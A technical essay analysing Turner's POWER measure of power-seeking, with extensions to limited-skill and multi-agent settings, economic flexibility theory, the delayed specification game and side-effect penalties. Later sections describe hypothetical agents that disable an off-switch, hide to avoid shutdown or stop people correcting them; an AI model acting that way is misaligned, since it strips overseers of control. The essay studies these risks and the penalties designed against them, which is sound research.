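Suppose a prisoner is in a cell with two buttons that do nothing. If the cell is a single terminal state, its POWER is 1/2 under uniform IID reward. If the state description also includes a log of which button the prisoner presses at each step, "in the cell, after pressing left" and "in the cell, after pressing right" are two states with unrelated rewards, and the prisoner can choose between them. After ten presses there are 1,024 possible logs. If the recording stops there, the prisoner's POWER approaches 1024/1025, or about 0.999, as γ approaches 1.

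Once every action is logged, a prisoner with two possible actions at each step has exactly the same POWER as a free person with two, even though the prisoner is as confined as before. In both cases, each state leads to two new states, each of those leads to two more, and no two paths ever meet. If the log never stops, POWER is the same in every state at every time.

A commenter called ofer objected to Turner's work, arguing that POWER depends on arbitrary modeling decisions unless we choose the reward distribution well. In ofer's example, a student describes every action in a blog that no one reads. Including the blog in the state turns the map of states into a tree with the same number of branches everywhere, which makes POWER equal in all states.

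Turner quotes the objection in *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics* and replies that these decisions are not arbitrary. When engineers train an agent, they decide what it observes and which actions it can take. Those choices and the way the world responds determine the states. In Pac-Man, for example, the states might be the possible game screens. The usual game screens don't give the agent inputs that distinguish an enormous number of terminal states after a ghost catches Pac-Man. A model with all those states would make dying optimal for most reward functions, but it would misdescribe the agent's inputs.

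Another commenter answered that this only moves the choice to an earlier point, since someone still has to decide on the agent's inputs. A designer could describe Pac-Man with three states: the start, being caught by the ghost and living happily ever after. Staying alive would then offer no more final outcomes than dying. Turner agreed that there is no single correct encoding, but claimed that nothing subjective is left once we know the environment, a particular agent's encoding and the distribution of reward functions we might give it.

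This seems right for a particular program, but it doesn't make uniform IID reward a sensible distribution for every encoding. The same discussion includes the example of a sales chatbot whose state is all the text so far. If the bot can keep adding text after the customer closes the browser window, POWER is the same in every state. Turner accepts this result because nothing in the conversation can expand or restrict the bot's ability to write.

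The commenter then imagined that the state included the position of every atom in an Earth-like world, and that one could still work out from it everything the bot had written. POWER would again be equal everywhere, although a bot that wanted to maximize a customer's payments might gain a lot from taking control of computers and preventing interference. Turner replied that this is only one reward function, and that under IID reward most others would not favor any particular kind of text. Both points are sound. An IID distribution gives almost no weight to goals about money, because it assigns unrelated rewards to worlds that differ by a single atom. The commenter thought that simpler reward functions, those with shorter descriptions, should be more probable.

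We can repair the prisoner example without removing the log by giving the same reward to states that differ only in their logs. The rewards are then no longer independent, pressing the buttons no longer affects the reward, and the POWER of the cell returns to 1/2. The log flattens POWER only when we also treat every possible log as something an agent might value for its own sake.

Goals over histories don't always have this effect. Suppose a free person moves between two rooms for ten steps, and the history records only which room they were in at each step. The free person can produce 1,024 histories and the prisoner only one, so for a very patient agent POWER is about 0.999 outside the cell and 1/2 inside it. If goals concerned only the final room, the free person would have two possible outcomes and a POWER of 2/3. Being free therefore raises POWER much more when goals concern the whole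 history than when they concern only the final room, as long as the history contains only things that imprisonment can restrict.

No engineer has fixed the list of states for people, so anyone measuring a prisoner's power has to decide whether two days in the cell that differ only in a diary entry are one outcome or two. Most people would consider them nearly the same for most purposes, but a prisoner who is writing a novel might disagree.

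## Agents with limited skill and agents that share the world

A kiosk sells a thousand scratch cards, and one of them wins a car. For a customer who wants the car, the best policy is to buy that card. POWER uses the value of the best policy for every goal, so it counts the customer as able to win, even though the customer can't tell which card to buy. Turner and colleagues raise this problem in an appendix to the 2021 version of their paper. They write that some policy does pick the winning lottery ticket, but that it seems wrong to say the buyer has the power to win.

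Whether POWER gives the right answer for a lottery depends on how we model it. If the organizers draw the number after selling the tickets, and the model treats the draw as chance, all tickets are equally good and POWER gives the right answer. With scratch cards, the printer has already determined which card wins, so the winning card is part of the present state and the optimal policy picks it, even though the customer doesn't know which card it is. Treating that ignorance as chance would fix the scratch-card case but not chess, where both players can see the whole board and still miss the best move.

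Turner described a more extreme case in a short talk in June 2020, *Power as Easily Exploitable Opportunities*. A dozen soldiers are about to shoot you. He said your average optimal value is probably still high, because some strange series of twitches would probably incapacitate everyone looking at you. Nobody knows whether such twitches exist, but if they do, POWER counts them, even though you have no hope of finding them before the soldiers fire. Turner's favorite solution is to stress the "I" in the question "How well could I achieve many goals?"

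### Replacing the optimal policy

The appendix does this with a function called **pol**. It takes a reward function and a discount rate and returns a policy, which is roughly the best one that the agent knows for that goal. The new measure is

POWER_pol(s, γ) = (1−γ) · E[V^pol_R(s′, γ)], with R drawn from D.

Here s′ is the state the agent reaches after following its policy for one step from s, and V^pol_R(s′, γ) is the expected discounted reward from following the same policy from there. The expectation is over the goal and any randomness in the first step. Reward is counted from s′ onward, so there is no need to subtract the reward at s. At γ = 1, the definition uses the limit as γ approaches 1. If pol returns an optimal policy for every goal, the result is ordinary POWER.

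Turner and his co-authors illustrate the definition with an agent that has 10^(10^10) actions. It starts in a state called *lobby*, where half of the actions lead to *left* and half to *right*. From *left*, half of the actions lead to one terminal state and half to another. From *right*, one action leads to a third terminal state, another leads to a fourth, and all the rest lead to a fifth.

An agent that explores by trying actions at random soon learns how to reach both terminal states beyond *left* and the common one beyond *right*. It will practically never find the two rare ones. A trillion attempts per second since the Big Bang would total about 4 × 10²⁹, which is negligible compared with a number with ten billion digits.

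With uniform IID reward and γ = 1, only the terminal state matters. An agent that knows nothing yet acts at random whatever its goal, so it expects the mean reward, 1/2. An agent that knows everything except the two rare actions goes to the best of three terminal states, which averages 3/4. A fully informed agent has all five to choose from and averages 5/6. We can work out the scores for *left* and *right* in the same way, if we assume that each agent also does its best from states it would rather have avoided:

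| Agent | *lobby* | *left* | *right* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at random | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Knows all but the two rare actions | 0.750 | 0.667 | 0.500 |
| Fully informed | 0.833 | 0.667 | 0.750 |

The fully informed agent has more power at *right*, where it can choose among three terminal states instead of two. The partly informed agent has more at *left*, because as far as it knows, *right* leads to only one place. Moving from *lobby* to *right* is therefore power-seeking for the first agent but not for the second. POWER_pol seems better for predicting behavior because, as Turner said on AXRP, an agent that doesn't know how to bring about the outcomes that would give it power won't seek them.

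The enormous number of actions makes the reversal sharp. In an environment with only a thousand actions, it would happen gradually. If an agent has tried a fraction q of the actions at *right*, it has found each rare one with probability q, and its expected score there is about

1/2 + q/3 − q²/12.

This passes 2/3, the score for *left*, when q is about 0.586. Someone facing a keypad with a thousand codes would do better at *left* until they had tried about 586 of them. An observer who doesn't know how long the person has been at the keypad can't tell which position gives more power.

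### Gaining power by learning

In the discussion after Turner's talk, Rob Miles asked how power could ever change over time. If you are in a box and can think of a good plan for getting out, don't you already have the power you would have outside? Turner called this the big issue with defining power by optimal value. A very patient optimal player can't expect to gain any power, although a less capable agent can. Turner replied that if escaping is too hard for you and someone opens the box, you have gained a lot of power.

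Turner and his co-authors conclude that a limited agent can gain power either by moving to a better state or by improving pol. For example, someone who spends an evening reading a machine's manual gains power, although nothing else in the room has changed. Ordinary POWER doesn't capture this gain because it assumes that the agent already acts optimally.

Two results that hold under optimal play can also fail when skill is limited. One is that a new option never lowers the score. Suppose a visitor who can't read the signs picks a door at random, and every goal is to reach either the beach or the cabin. With two doors, the visitor succeeds half the time. Adding a third door that leads to a place nobody wants lowers the success rate to one third.

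The other is that, under IID reward, no state scores below the mean. An agent at *fork* that always mistakenly goes to the worse of *beach* and *cabin* scores 1/3. At *end*, where it has nothing to decide, it would score 1/2. This agent therefore gains power by moving to a place where it can't make any decisions. That is a strange claim about power, though it is reasonable to say that some people, such as gamblers kept out of casinos, do better with fewer choices.

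### What we have to know about the agent

Unlike ordinary POWER, POWER_pol needs a model of the agent that covers goals the agent has never had.

Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, raised this difficulty after the talk. A program that has learned to play an Atari game is the product of a learning algorithm and has no obvious place to insert a different goal. Turner answered that the split between goal and algorithm is a useful abstraction even where it isn't literally true, but he agreed that anyone calculating the measure for a real agent would have to worry about it. Ben Pace then asked how to tell which policies a person or an AI system can find. Turner suggested limiting how much the algorithm has observed, or stopping its search after a certain time, and added, "I don't have clean answers for this yet."

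The 2021 definition also leaves open how much future learning to count. In it, pol returns one fixed policy, which the agent follows from then on. A tourist who has just arrived in a city would get the same score as someone who wanders at random forever, even if the tourist has a map in their bag. Turner's talk suggests a way around this by having the algorithm take in everything the agent has observed, so the agent's behavior can improve over time. The tourist's score then depends on how fast they learn, which we also have to model.

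The table shows that we can't treat POWER as measuring the position and pol as adding the agent's skill, and then report the two separately. Moving from *left* to *right* and learning the two rare actions together raise the score from 0.667 to 0.750. If the agent learns the actions first, learning adds nothing and moving adds 0.083. If it moves first, moving lowers the score by 0.167 and learning then raises it by 0.250. How much of the gain comes from skill therefore depends on the order. We can still compare positions for a given agent, or agents in a given position.

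Neither measure handles specialists well. A commenter on one of Harris's posts imagined a superhuman paperclip-making machine built to be hopeless at anything else. Most people would call it powerful, but POWER_pol gives it a low score because it would fail at nearly every other goal. Ordinary POWER may give it a high score, but only because a different mind in control of the same factories could do a great deal with them. Harris replied that such a machine would first accumulate POWER, perhaps by turning the Earth into computing hardware, and then use it to make paperclips. This reply describes the machine's resources well but doesn't address the commenter's point about skill.

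Later measures still need a model of the agent. Heitzig and Potham assume that people act partly from habit and partly by imperfect calculation. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) also take as given how a person would act for each goal. They note that their results hold for the modeled person and apply to the real person only as far as the model is accurate.

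### Power when others also choose

The second difficulty is that what you can achieve in front of the soldiers depends on what they do. A Markov decision process treats them as part of the environment, like the weather. This works if we know how they will behave and their behavior doesn't depend on your plans.

When other agents can also choose, a person's attainable utility has no single value until we specify how the others act. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives a small example in which two players choose at random with fixed probabilities. Because the second player doesn't respond as well as possible, the first earns 1.974 more than the value of the game, which is the most the first could guarantee against an opponent who did.

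In a research project that Turner mentored, Jacob Stavrianos extended POWER to games in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*. His example is a team project where you have a goal for the final product. You can achieve a lot if your teammates do whatever you ask, but very little if they spend the meeting breaking your laptop. Usually they do neither, because they have their own goals.

His definition is for games in which everyone moves once, at the same time. Each player first learns their own goal, drawn from a joint distribution that all the players know. A strategy gives a player's action, possibly random, for each goal they might have. To find one player's POWER, we ignore that player's own strategy, hold everyone else's fixed, let the player choose the best action for each goal, and average the expected rewards over goals.

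Stavrianos proves that in a constant-sum game, where the players' rewards always add up to the same number c, the players' POWER scores add up to at least c. They add up to exactly c only if everyone is already playing as well as possible against the others (a Nash equilibrium). The sum is at least c because each player's best action yields at least as much reward as the player's actual behavior, and the rewards from all the players' actual behavior add up to c.

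Two players each choose heads or tails. Ann wins 1 if the coins match and Bob wins 1 if they don't, so c is 1. If Ann plays heads 80 percent of the time and Bob plays heads 60 percent of the time, Ann could win 60 percent of rounds by always playing heads, and Bob could win 80 percent by always playing tails. Their POWER adds up to 1.4. If Ann improves her play by tossing a fair coin, Bob can no longer win more than 50 percent, and the total falls to 1.1. Ann's own POWER is still 0.6, because it depends only on how Bob plays.

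Stavrianos concludes that power becomes scarcer as agents get smarter and take the opportunities open to them. He admits that it seems odd at first for total power to fall as people play better. It seems odd because the total adds up scores that each measure what one agent could get if the others didn't react. Ann and Bob have only 1 to share, so they can't both get the amounts their scores indicate.

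The constant-sum condition is also very restrictive. If Ann's rewards changed while Bob's stayed the same, the sum would change, so their goals can't vary independently. The theorem therefore covers outright opponents but not two people who want unrelated things.

At the other extreme, Stavrianos suspected that if all players have identical rewards, each has as much POWER as in the best case. This also requires the players to settle on the best way to pursue their shared goal. Suppose two friends both get 2 if they meet at the good café, 1 if they meet at the bad one and 0 if they miss each other. If each expects the other at the bad café, neither can get more than 1 by changing plans alone, although the best case is 2.

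### A human and a faster learner

Harris wanted a measure for agents that act over many steps. He has two agents, which stand for a human and a powerful AI system, learn one after the other. If both instead played optimally against each other, the game could have several equilibria, and POWER would depend on which one we chose.

First, the AI moves at random, as if it were part of nature, and the human learns the best policy for each of many reward functions. Harris then freezes the human's policies and finds the AI's best policy for each pair of human and AI reward functions. The AI's POWER is the average value it gets from these policies. The human's POWER is the average value of the frozen policies now that the AI pursues its own goals.

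| | Stavrianos | Harris |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | One simultaneous move | Many steps on a grid |
| What the others do | Any strategies we specify | The human keeps to policies learned before the AI arrived; the AI responds optimally to them |
| What the assessed player does | Takes the best action for each goal | The AI plays optimally; the human doesn't adapt |

The human's score is a case of POWER_pol in which pol returns a policy that used to be the best. Harris justifies the order of learning by assuming that an AI will learn so much faster than people that people will seem to stand still. The definition is therefore of little use for analyzing a contest between equals, such as two well-matched chess players.

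Harris first tried it on a three-by-three grid where the agents could pass through each other. When both had the same reward function, they had the same POWER in every state. The human had slightly more POWER when the AI was in the center and the human in a corner (0.921) than when they swapped places (0.914). This makes sense because only the AI can adapt, so its freedom of movement is worth more to both.

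When the two agents' goals were unrelated, their POWER scores had a correlation of about −0.5 across states, so states where one agent had high POWER tended to be states where the other had low POWER. Harris calls this "instrumental misalignment by default". He then gave the agents identical goals with some probability and unrelated goals otherwise. The correlation stayed negative until that probability reached about 0.2.

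Harris and Simon Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, found the same pattern in a maze with 31 cells. At γ = 0.1, the human's POWER was 0.680 when the AI was in a corridor and 0.653 when the AI was at a junction, where it could move in more directions. This is surprising at first, because the agents could still pass through each other, so neither could block the other.

This happens because Harris and Suo drew a separate reward for every *pair* of positions, so the human cares where the AI is as well as where he is. Suppose the human can go to either of two cells and only the next step counts. If the AI has just one place to go, the human gets the better of two uniform draws, which averages 2/3. If the AI has two places to go, each of the human's options is worth the average of two draws, because he has to choose before he knows where the AI will be. The better of two such options has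 an expected value of about 0.617. Meanwhile, the AI's own POWER rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

In this example, the human loses only predictability because of the AI. If each agent cared only about its own cell, two agents that can pass through each other would not affect each other's scores, and the correlation between those scores across all pairs of positions would be exactly zero. The negative correlation is therefore weaker evidence of competition than it seems. People often care where others are and what they are doing, but they don't assign an unrelated reward to every possible arrangement.

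The agents can get in each other's way once they may no longer share a cell. Harris and Suo added this rule and measured the correlations again:

| Discount rate | Agents can share a cell | Agents can't share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| γ = 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The rule makes the conflict slightly milder for short-sighted agents. When they stand next to each other, each now blocks one of the other's possible moves, so both have more POWER when they are apart. But the rule makes the conflict worse for farsighted agents. The maze has a dead-end corridor, and the AI has the most POWER when the human is inside it and the AI is close enough to block the exit. This advantage appeared fairly abruptly as γ rose above 0.9.

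This is a clearer case of one agent's power coming at another's expense, because the human actually loses the ability to leave. Harris and Suo describe their results as examples of what can happen, not as a systematic study. They always had the AI move at random while the human was learning, but early tests suggested that the human tends to be easier to exploit later if the AI follows a deterministic rule in that phase instead.

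### Giving up options to gain an advantage

Someone who blocks a corridor also gives up the freedom to walk away from it. A commenter gave Harris a purer case from bargaining. Fred wants to buy a used car, and he and the seller would both accept any price between $5,000 and $10,000. Fred publicly commits, in a way the seller can verify, never to pay more than $5,000. The seller's best move is now to take the $5,000. Fred seems to have gained power by reducing his options.

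Harris replied that this is one of a class of strategies that sacrifice some of your own options to constrain your opponent's. He thought that which effect is stronger depends on the context, and he wasn't sure how the car sale would turn out. He pointed to the corridor, where the AI had more POWER when it could block the exit than when it was blocking it. Similarly, keeping the option of making a commitment can be valuable, whether or not making one is a good idea.

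A small calculation supports him. Suppose that the two would normally split the difference at $7,500. Fred may want to pay as little as possible, or he may want to pay as much as possible because the seller is a friend in need. Score each goal from 0 to 1 over the range of prices:

| Fred's position | Pay little | Pay a lot | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has no way to commit | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Has already committed | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
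| Can still choose whether to commit | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the goals are equally likely, Fred has the most power while he can still choose. Committing doubles what he can get for one goal but ruins the other, so his average across the two goals falls. So much of what the commenter noticed is a gain in attainable utility for Fred's actual goal, which need not be a gain in power.

Part of the objection remains. If Fred wants to pay little with probability p, his average is 1 − p/2 without any way to commit and p once he has committed. For p above 2/3, he therefore has more power with fewer options. This happens because the seller responds to his loss of options, and it could never happen under optimal play against a fixed environment.

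The corridor is not a good model of that response. The AI physically removes some of the human's moves by blocking the exit, whereas Fred's seller can still ask for $7,500 but no longer expects to get it. Stavrianos's definition can't represent this either, because everyone moves at once and the seller can't react to an announcement. The announcement would have to be an earlier move, and her strategy would have to specify how she responds to it.

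In Harris's experiments, the human is the one who has made a commitment, because his policy is frozen while the AI learns it and adapts to it. A commitment helps only if the person making it has considered how the other side will respond. The human gains nothing from his because he chose the policy for a world without a capable AI.

A full treatment would have to count Fred before and after his announcement as two different states, and say what the seller believes in each. In the 2025 version of their paper, Heitzig and Potham do this for a robot that makes promises to people. Each promise removes some of the robot's later actions, and different histories of promises count as different states. They assume that people prepare for the worst action the robot has not ruled out, so a promise can only improve what people expect to achieve. Heitzig and Potham say they chose this assumption to give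 the robot a reason to make promises, not because it is realistic.

It suits promises of help, such as labeling a button correctly and sticking to the label. It doesn't explain Fred's success, because a seller who always prepares for the worst already expects him to refuse, so she learns nothing from his vow to do so. To explain why she lowers her price, we have to assume a seller who expected to get more before he spoke.

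She could also have made a vow first. If she has publicly sworn never to sell for less than $10,000, Fred does best to pay that price. But if he makes his own vow before he hears of hers, there is no sale.

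## Acting before the goal is known

A taxi driver without a passenger has to choose where to wait before anyone calls. An agent in this position should maximize average optimal value, whether or not that quantity is a good definition of "power".

In the 2020 version of their paper, Turner et al. describe an agent that receives one task after another from a known probability distribution. Between tasks it has as much time as it needs, and it can get from any state to any other. To get the most reward over time, it should use each break to go to the state with the highest average optimal value.

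Suppose 20 percent of a driver's calls are for airport trips and the rest are for trips in town. After costs, the driver earns:

| Waiting place | Airport trip | Town trip | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport | $60 | $4 | $15.20 |
| Town center | $40 | $12 | $17.60 |

Over a thousand calls, waiting in the center earns about $2,400 more. The average is the right measure because the earnings add up. Dollars also put the two kinds of trip on a common scale, where an airport trip counts for more because it pays more, so the hidden weights that cause problems for POWER cause none here.

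The average is right even for a driver who will only ever get one call and so can't count on good and bad luck balancing out. This assumes that the numbers measure how much the driver values each result, with any dislike of risk already included, as in standard expected utility theory.

### Kreps on flexibility

Economists had studied this kind of choice forty years earlier. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considers a person who chooses a set of options now and one item from it later, like someone who books a restaurant today and orders tomorrow. If the diner already knew what they would want, a menu with fish and chicken would be worth only as much as the better dish. Kreps allows the menu to be worth more than either dish alone.

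He starts from a person's ranking of menus. Apart from being complete and consistent, the ranking has to meet two conditions:

- A menu is at least as good as any smaller menu it contains.
- If adding certain items to a menu doesn't improve it, adding them to a larger menu that contains it doesn't help either.

Kreps proves that, with finitely many items, a ranking meets these conditions exactly when we can reproduce it by giving each menu X the value

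v(X) = Σ max U(x, s),

where the sum runs over a finite list of possible future tastes s, U(x, s) is the value of item x under taste s, and the maximum is over the items x in X. Suppose that under one taste fish is worth 3 and chicken 1, and under the other fish is worth 0 and chicken 2. Each dish alone then has a value of 3, and the menu with both has a value of 5.

Average optimal value has the same form. The menu is the set of visit distributions available from a state, the tastes are reward functions, and a weighted average replaces the sum. In economics, Nehring (1999) calls this kind of average "expected indirect utility".

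Turner, however, starts with a chosen reward distribution and calculates how good each state is, while Kreps starts with the ranking of menus and shows that the person behaves *as if* uncertain about future tastes. His theorem gives some support to the form of the measure, because its two conditions are mild, but it doesn't determine which goals to include, since quite different lists of tastes can produce the same ranking. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, get a unique list by letting people rank a richer collection of menus, including menus of lotteries.

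Kreps's sum also contains no probabilities. Sadowski (2009) points out in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility* that representations of this type can't separate tastes from beliefs about them. This is the problem we met earlier, where a goal's scale acts as a hidden weight.

Sadowski addresses this by looking at how a person's choice of menus changes with new information. For example, a traveler will need either an umbrella or sunglasses. Under one weather forecast, she would pay $5 to add an umbrella to her bag and $2 to add sunglasses. Under another, she would pay $2 for the umbrella and $3.20 for the sunglasses. Many combinations of values and probabilities fit the first forecast. If the forecast changes only her beliefs, just one combination fits both: the umbrella is worth $10 in the rain, the sunglasses are worth $4 in the sun, and the chance of rain is 50 percent under the first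 forecast and 20 percent under the second. Ahn and Sarver instead separate values from probabilities by also observing what people later pick from the menu.

Neither approach helps with uniform IID reward, because nobody holds those goals and so nobody's choices can reveal how much they matter.

Kreps's diner orders only once. Krishna and Sadowski, in *Dynamic Preference for Flexibility*, extend the model to people who remain uncertain over time about their tastes for immediate consumption. Such a person has a reason to keep options open after the first choice, while an agent in the POWER formula has none because its goal never changes.

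### The delayed specification game

In 2022, Turner and colleagues modeled the waiting problem as a game between a human and an assistant, called the **delayed specification game**. Both can see the state of the world, but only the human knows the true reward function. At a random step t, the human tells the assistant the whole reward function at once. Until then the human does nothing, and the assistant has no other way to learn about the goal. One of their examples is a restaurant that has to prepare for a range of orders before a customer arrives.

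Once the assistant knows the goal, it should simply follow an optimal policy. The difficult part is what to do before. Theorem 2.7 of the paper is the split into mean reward and POWER that we met earlier. In full, the expected value of a plan for the waiting period, rescaled by 1−γ, is

(1−γ) · E[R̄(s₀) + γR̄(s₁) + … + γ^t R̄(s_t)] + E[γ^(t+1) · POWER(s_t, γ)],

where R̄(s) is the mean reward of state s across all the goals the human might have.

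The proof separates the rewards before and after the assistant learns the goal at step t. Before step t, its behavior can't depend on the goal, so its expected reward in each state it visits is that state's mean reward. From step t on, it acts optimally for the true goal, so its expected return is the average optimal value of s_t, discounted by γ^t. The proof then splits that average optimal value into the mean reward at s_t and the POWER of s_t, which excludes the reward at s_t.

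POWER matters only in the state the assistant is in when it learns the goal. Suppose the assistant has to go from some other state to either *fork* or *queue*, with uniform IID reward and γ = 0.5. *Fork* leads directly to two terminal states, and *queue* leads through *desk* to three.

| The assistant learns its goal | Plan: go to *fork* | Plan: go to *queue* |
|---|---|---|
| At step 1, on arrival | 0.542 | 0.531 |
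| At step 2 | 0.500 | 0.531 |
| At step 3 or later | 0.500 | 0.500 |

*Fork* has more POWER at this discount rate, but going there is better only if the assistant learns its goal on arrival. If it learns its goal one step later, it has already had to pick *beach* or *cabin* without knowing its goal, whereas at *desk* it could still choose. If it learns its goal at step 1 with probability q and at step 2 otherwise, *fork* is the better plan only when q is above 3/4. So the assistant has to consider where it will be when it learns its goal, rather than just move to the neighboring state with the most POWER.

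Only the POWER term matters if every state has the same mean reward, or in the limit γ = 1, where a finite wait has no weight. Only mean reward matters if every state has the same POWER, or in the limit where the human never says anything.

The problem becomes much easier to solve if the human has the same chance p of speaking at every step. The assistant can then treat the waiting period as an ordinary Markov decision process in which each state has the reward

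(1−p) · R̄(s) + p · V*_avg(s, γ)

and the discount rate is (1−p)γ. The lower discount rate reflects the chance that the wait will be over. How long the assistant has already waited makes no difference, so one fixed policy is enough. If designers know only that they will probably need about 20 steps, Turner and colleagues recommend p = 1/20, because a constant chance adds the least information beyond that average.

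For example, suppose γ = 0.9 and the assistant can wait in a depot or in a mine. The depot has a mean reward of 0.5 per step and an average optimal value of 7. The mine has a mean reward of 0.6 but an average optimal value of only 6, because the assistant could never leave. Waiting in the depot gives up 0.1 of mean reward per step and gains 1 in average optimal value when the goal arrives. It is therefore better to wait in the depot if the odds p/(1−p) are above 0.1, which means that p is above 1/11 and the expected wait is less than 11 steps.

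In his dissertation, Turner interprets these odds as the right weight for preserving future options. The weight approaches 0 as p does, but he mistakenly writes that it grows without limit, and so concludes that the agent should be more conservative when correction will come later. In the example, a longer wait makes the mine more attractive, which fits the result that an assistant who never learns the goal should maximize mean reward.

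The theorem depends on the human telling the truth. If the message is wrong, the assistant will pursue the wrong goal optimally, and more POWER may only let it do more damage. The theorem also assumes that the assistant cannot affect when the message comes. In the table above, an assistant at *fork* gains 0.042 by learning its goal at step 1 instead of step 2, so it would have a reason to ask if it could, which the formula for POWER does not account for.

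Real systems may also have reasons to avoid the message. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent that shares our environment might stop us from correcting it so that it can keep pursuing its present objective, or might go so far away that we can no longer easily reach it. Maximizing POWER in such an environment may therefore be a bad idea, even though it is optimal in the game when all mean rewards are equal.

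### Penalizing changes in attainable utility

An older method had the same motivation but used a different formula. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, imagine designers who give a factory robot an imperfect reward function, notice mistakes and correct it. The correction comes too late if the robot has already broken expensive equipment. Their method, **attainable utility preservation**, therefore subtracts a penalty from the reward for the current task. In the form used in the 2022 paper, the penalty for taking action a in state s is

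(λ/N) · Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, nothing)|.

Here Q_i(s, a) is the attainable utility for an auxiliary goal i if the agent takes action a and then pursues that goal. The second term is the same quantity if the agent does nothing for one step first. N is the number of auxiliary goals, and λ sets the severity of the penalty. (The 2019 version divides by the total attainable utility after doing nothing, instead of by N.)

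The auxiliary goals don't have to include the correct one. In a small grid where the shortest route pushes a crate irreversibly into a corner, five randomly drawn auxiliary reward functions were enough to make the agent go around the crate.

The penalty takes the absolute value of each change before averaging. Suppose someone trades a piano for a van. Attainable utility rises by 1 for a goal about moving furniture and falls by 1 for a goal about music. The average over the two goals is unchanged, but the average absolute change is 1. The last column below counts only losses, as in the method of *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025):

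| Changes for two goals | Change in the average | Average absolute change | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 and −1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| +1 and +1 | +1 | 1 | 0 |
| −1 and −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

In the delayed specification game, the trade would be harmless if the two goals were equally likely, and gaining ability for both goals would be good. Turner and colleagues rewrite the solution for a constant chance p so that it resembles the penalty. The reward becomes the mean reward minus p/(1−p) times the fall in average optimal value compared with having done nothing. Unlike the penalty, their formula has no absolute value, and the comparison with doing nothing doesn't affect the solution because it subtracts the same amount whatever the agent does.

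So the game supports using the average but gives no reason to penalize gains. The 2019 paper penalizes them because designers have to remain able to make the correction. Suppose a robot will be shut down if it does nothing. Hiding would preserve its ability to pursue almost every goal, so a rule that penalizes only losses would not penalize hiding, and a rule based on the average would reward it. The absolute penalty would penalize hiding because it changes what the robot can do compared with doing nothing.

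Turner and colleagues tested this in a grid where the agent could disable its off-switch on the way to its goal. A version that looked nine steps ahead left the switch alone, but it failed when it penalized only losses. Looking ahead was essential because a penalty based on one step is small even when the action determines whether the agent stays on. With an auxiliary goal of staying switched on and γ = 0.996, the attainable utility is 250 if the agent disables the switch now and 249 if it does nothing for one step, because it can still disable the switch at the next step. The one-step penalty therefore reflects a change of only 1.

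The absolute value is thus a safeguard for a situation that the delayed specification game assumes will not occur. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) makes this safeguard stricter. It ranks a version of the penalty above the agent's task, so no amount of task reward can make up for a larger penalty. It also ranks keeping people's access to the off-switch as a separate requirement.

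### Future tasks with a single goal state

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, stay closer to the average. They suppose that after the current task the agent may get another, and that the new task is to reach one particular state, with every state equally likely. At each step they add

β(1−γ) · Σ F(i) · E[γ^N_i(s)]

to the agent's reward. F(i) is the probability of task i, N_i(s) is the number of steps the agent needs to reach its goal state from s, and β says how much future tasks matter. The factor 1−γ is the chance that the current task ends at this step. Turner and colleagues describe this as approximately a special case of their result for a constant p, with one-state goals as the reward distribution.

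Used alone, this reward can lead the agent to interfere with what people are doing. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' test grids, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a person who will eat it. Once the person has eaten it, the agent can't complete any task that needs the sushi, so it does better to take the dish off the belt.

In another case, the world has two states and will move irreversibly from the first to the second unless the agent prevents it. The agent gains by preventing the move unless tasks in the second state are at least 1/(1−γ) times as likely as tasks in the first, which is 100 times at γ = 0.99. An agent that maximizes its average ability over future tasks therefore has a reason to stop people from using things up.

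Krakovna and colleagues correct this by comparing the agent with one that has done nothing since the start. In a deterministic environment, each task then counts only up to the value it would have had for the inactive agent. The sushi would have been eaten anyway, so saving it earns nothing. But the corrected measure is no longer average optimal value, because it counts losses but not gains. In tests where the values were calculated exactly, the agent interfered with the sushi once per episode without the correction and never interfered with the correction. It avoided breaking a vase and trapping a box in both cases. When a small neural network estimated the values, the correction reduced interference from 0.64 times per episode to 0.05.

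*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes that both this method and attainable utility preservation protect the agent's own options. On AXRP, Daniel Filan objected that a robot breaking a vase matters because the vase's owner can no longer use it. Turner replied that as long as people can redirect the robot, they can still get at least what it remains able to provide. He added that what the robot can do and what people can get don't match exactly, since a robot might be able to drink more coffee per minute than its owner. He agreed that the method implicitly relies on people being able to correct the agent.

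### Testing the delayed specification score

Turner and colleagues tested their account of the problem in two small grids, the one with the crate and another in which a person paced across the agent's route. An ordinary agent followed the best policy for reaching a marked goal cell. A second agent had the same task but was also given the attainable utility penalty, with 20 random auxiliary goals, λ = 0.01 and γ = 0.996.

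After ten steps, the researchers corrected both agents. Each agent's score for a possible true goal was the discounted reward it had collected by then, plus the discounted optimal value of the state it had reached. Neither agent had seen these goals. The first set consisted of 1,000 reward functions with uniform IID rewards. The second contained a single goal, with a reward of 1 for being at the goal cell and −2 for the side effect (trapping the crate or bumping into the person). The third was the exact opposite of the second. Turner and colleagues report how far the penalized agent was ahead:

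| True goals | Crate | Pacing person |
|---|---|---|
| Random: mean lead | 15.59 | 1.22 |
| Random: median lead | 10.27 | −0.03 |
| Random: share of goals with a lead | 78% | 49% |
| Reach the cell, avoid the side effect | 472 | 495 |
| The opposite | −2 | −20 |

A reward of −2 at every future step adds up to −500 at this discount rate, so the leads of 472 and 495 are smaller than they look. As Turner and colleagues say, the leads are also unsurprising, because they designed the penalty to pass these tests.

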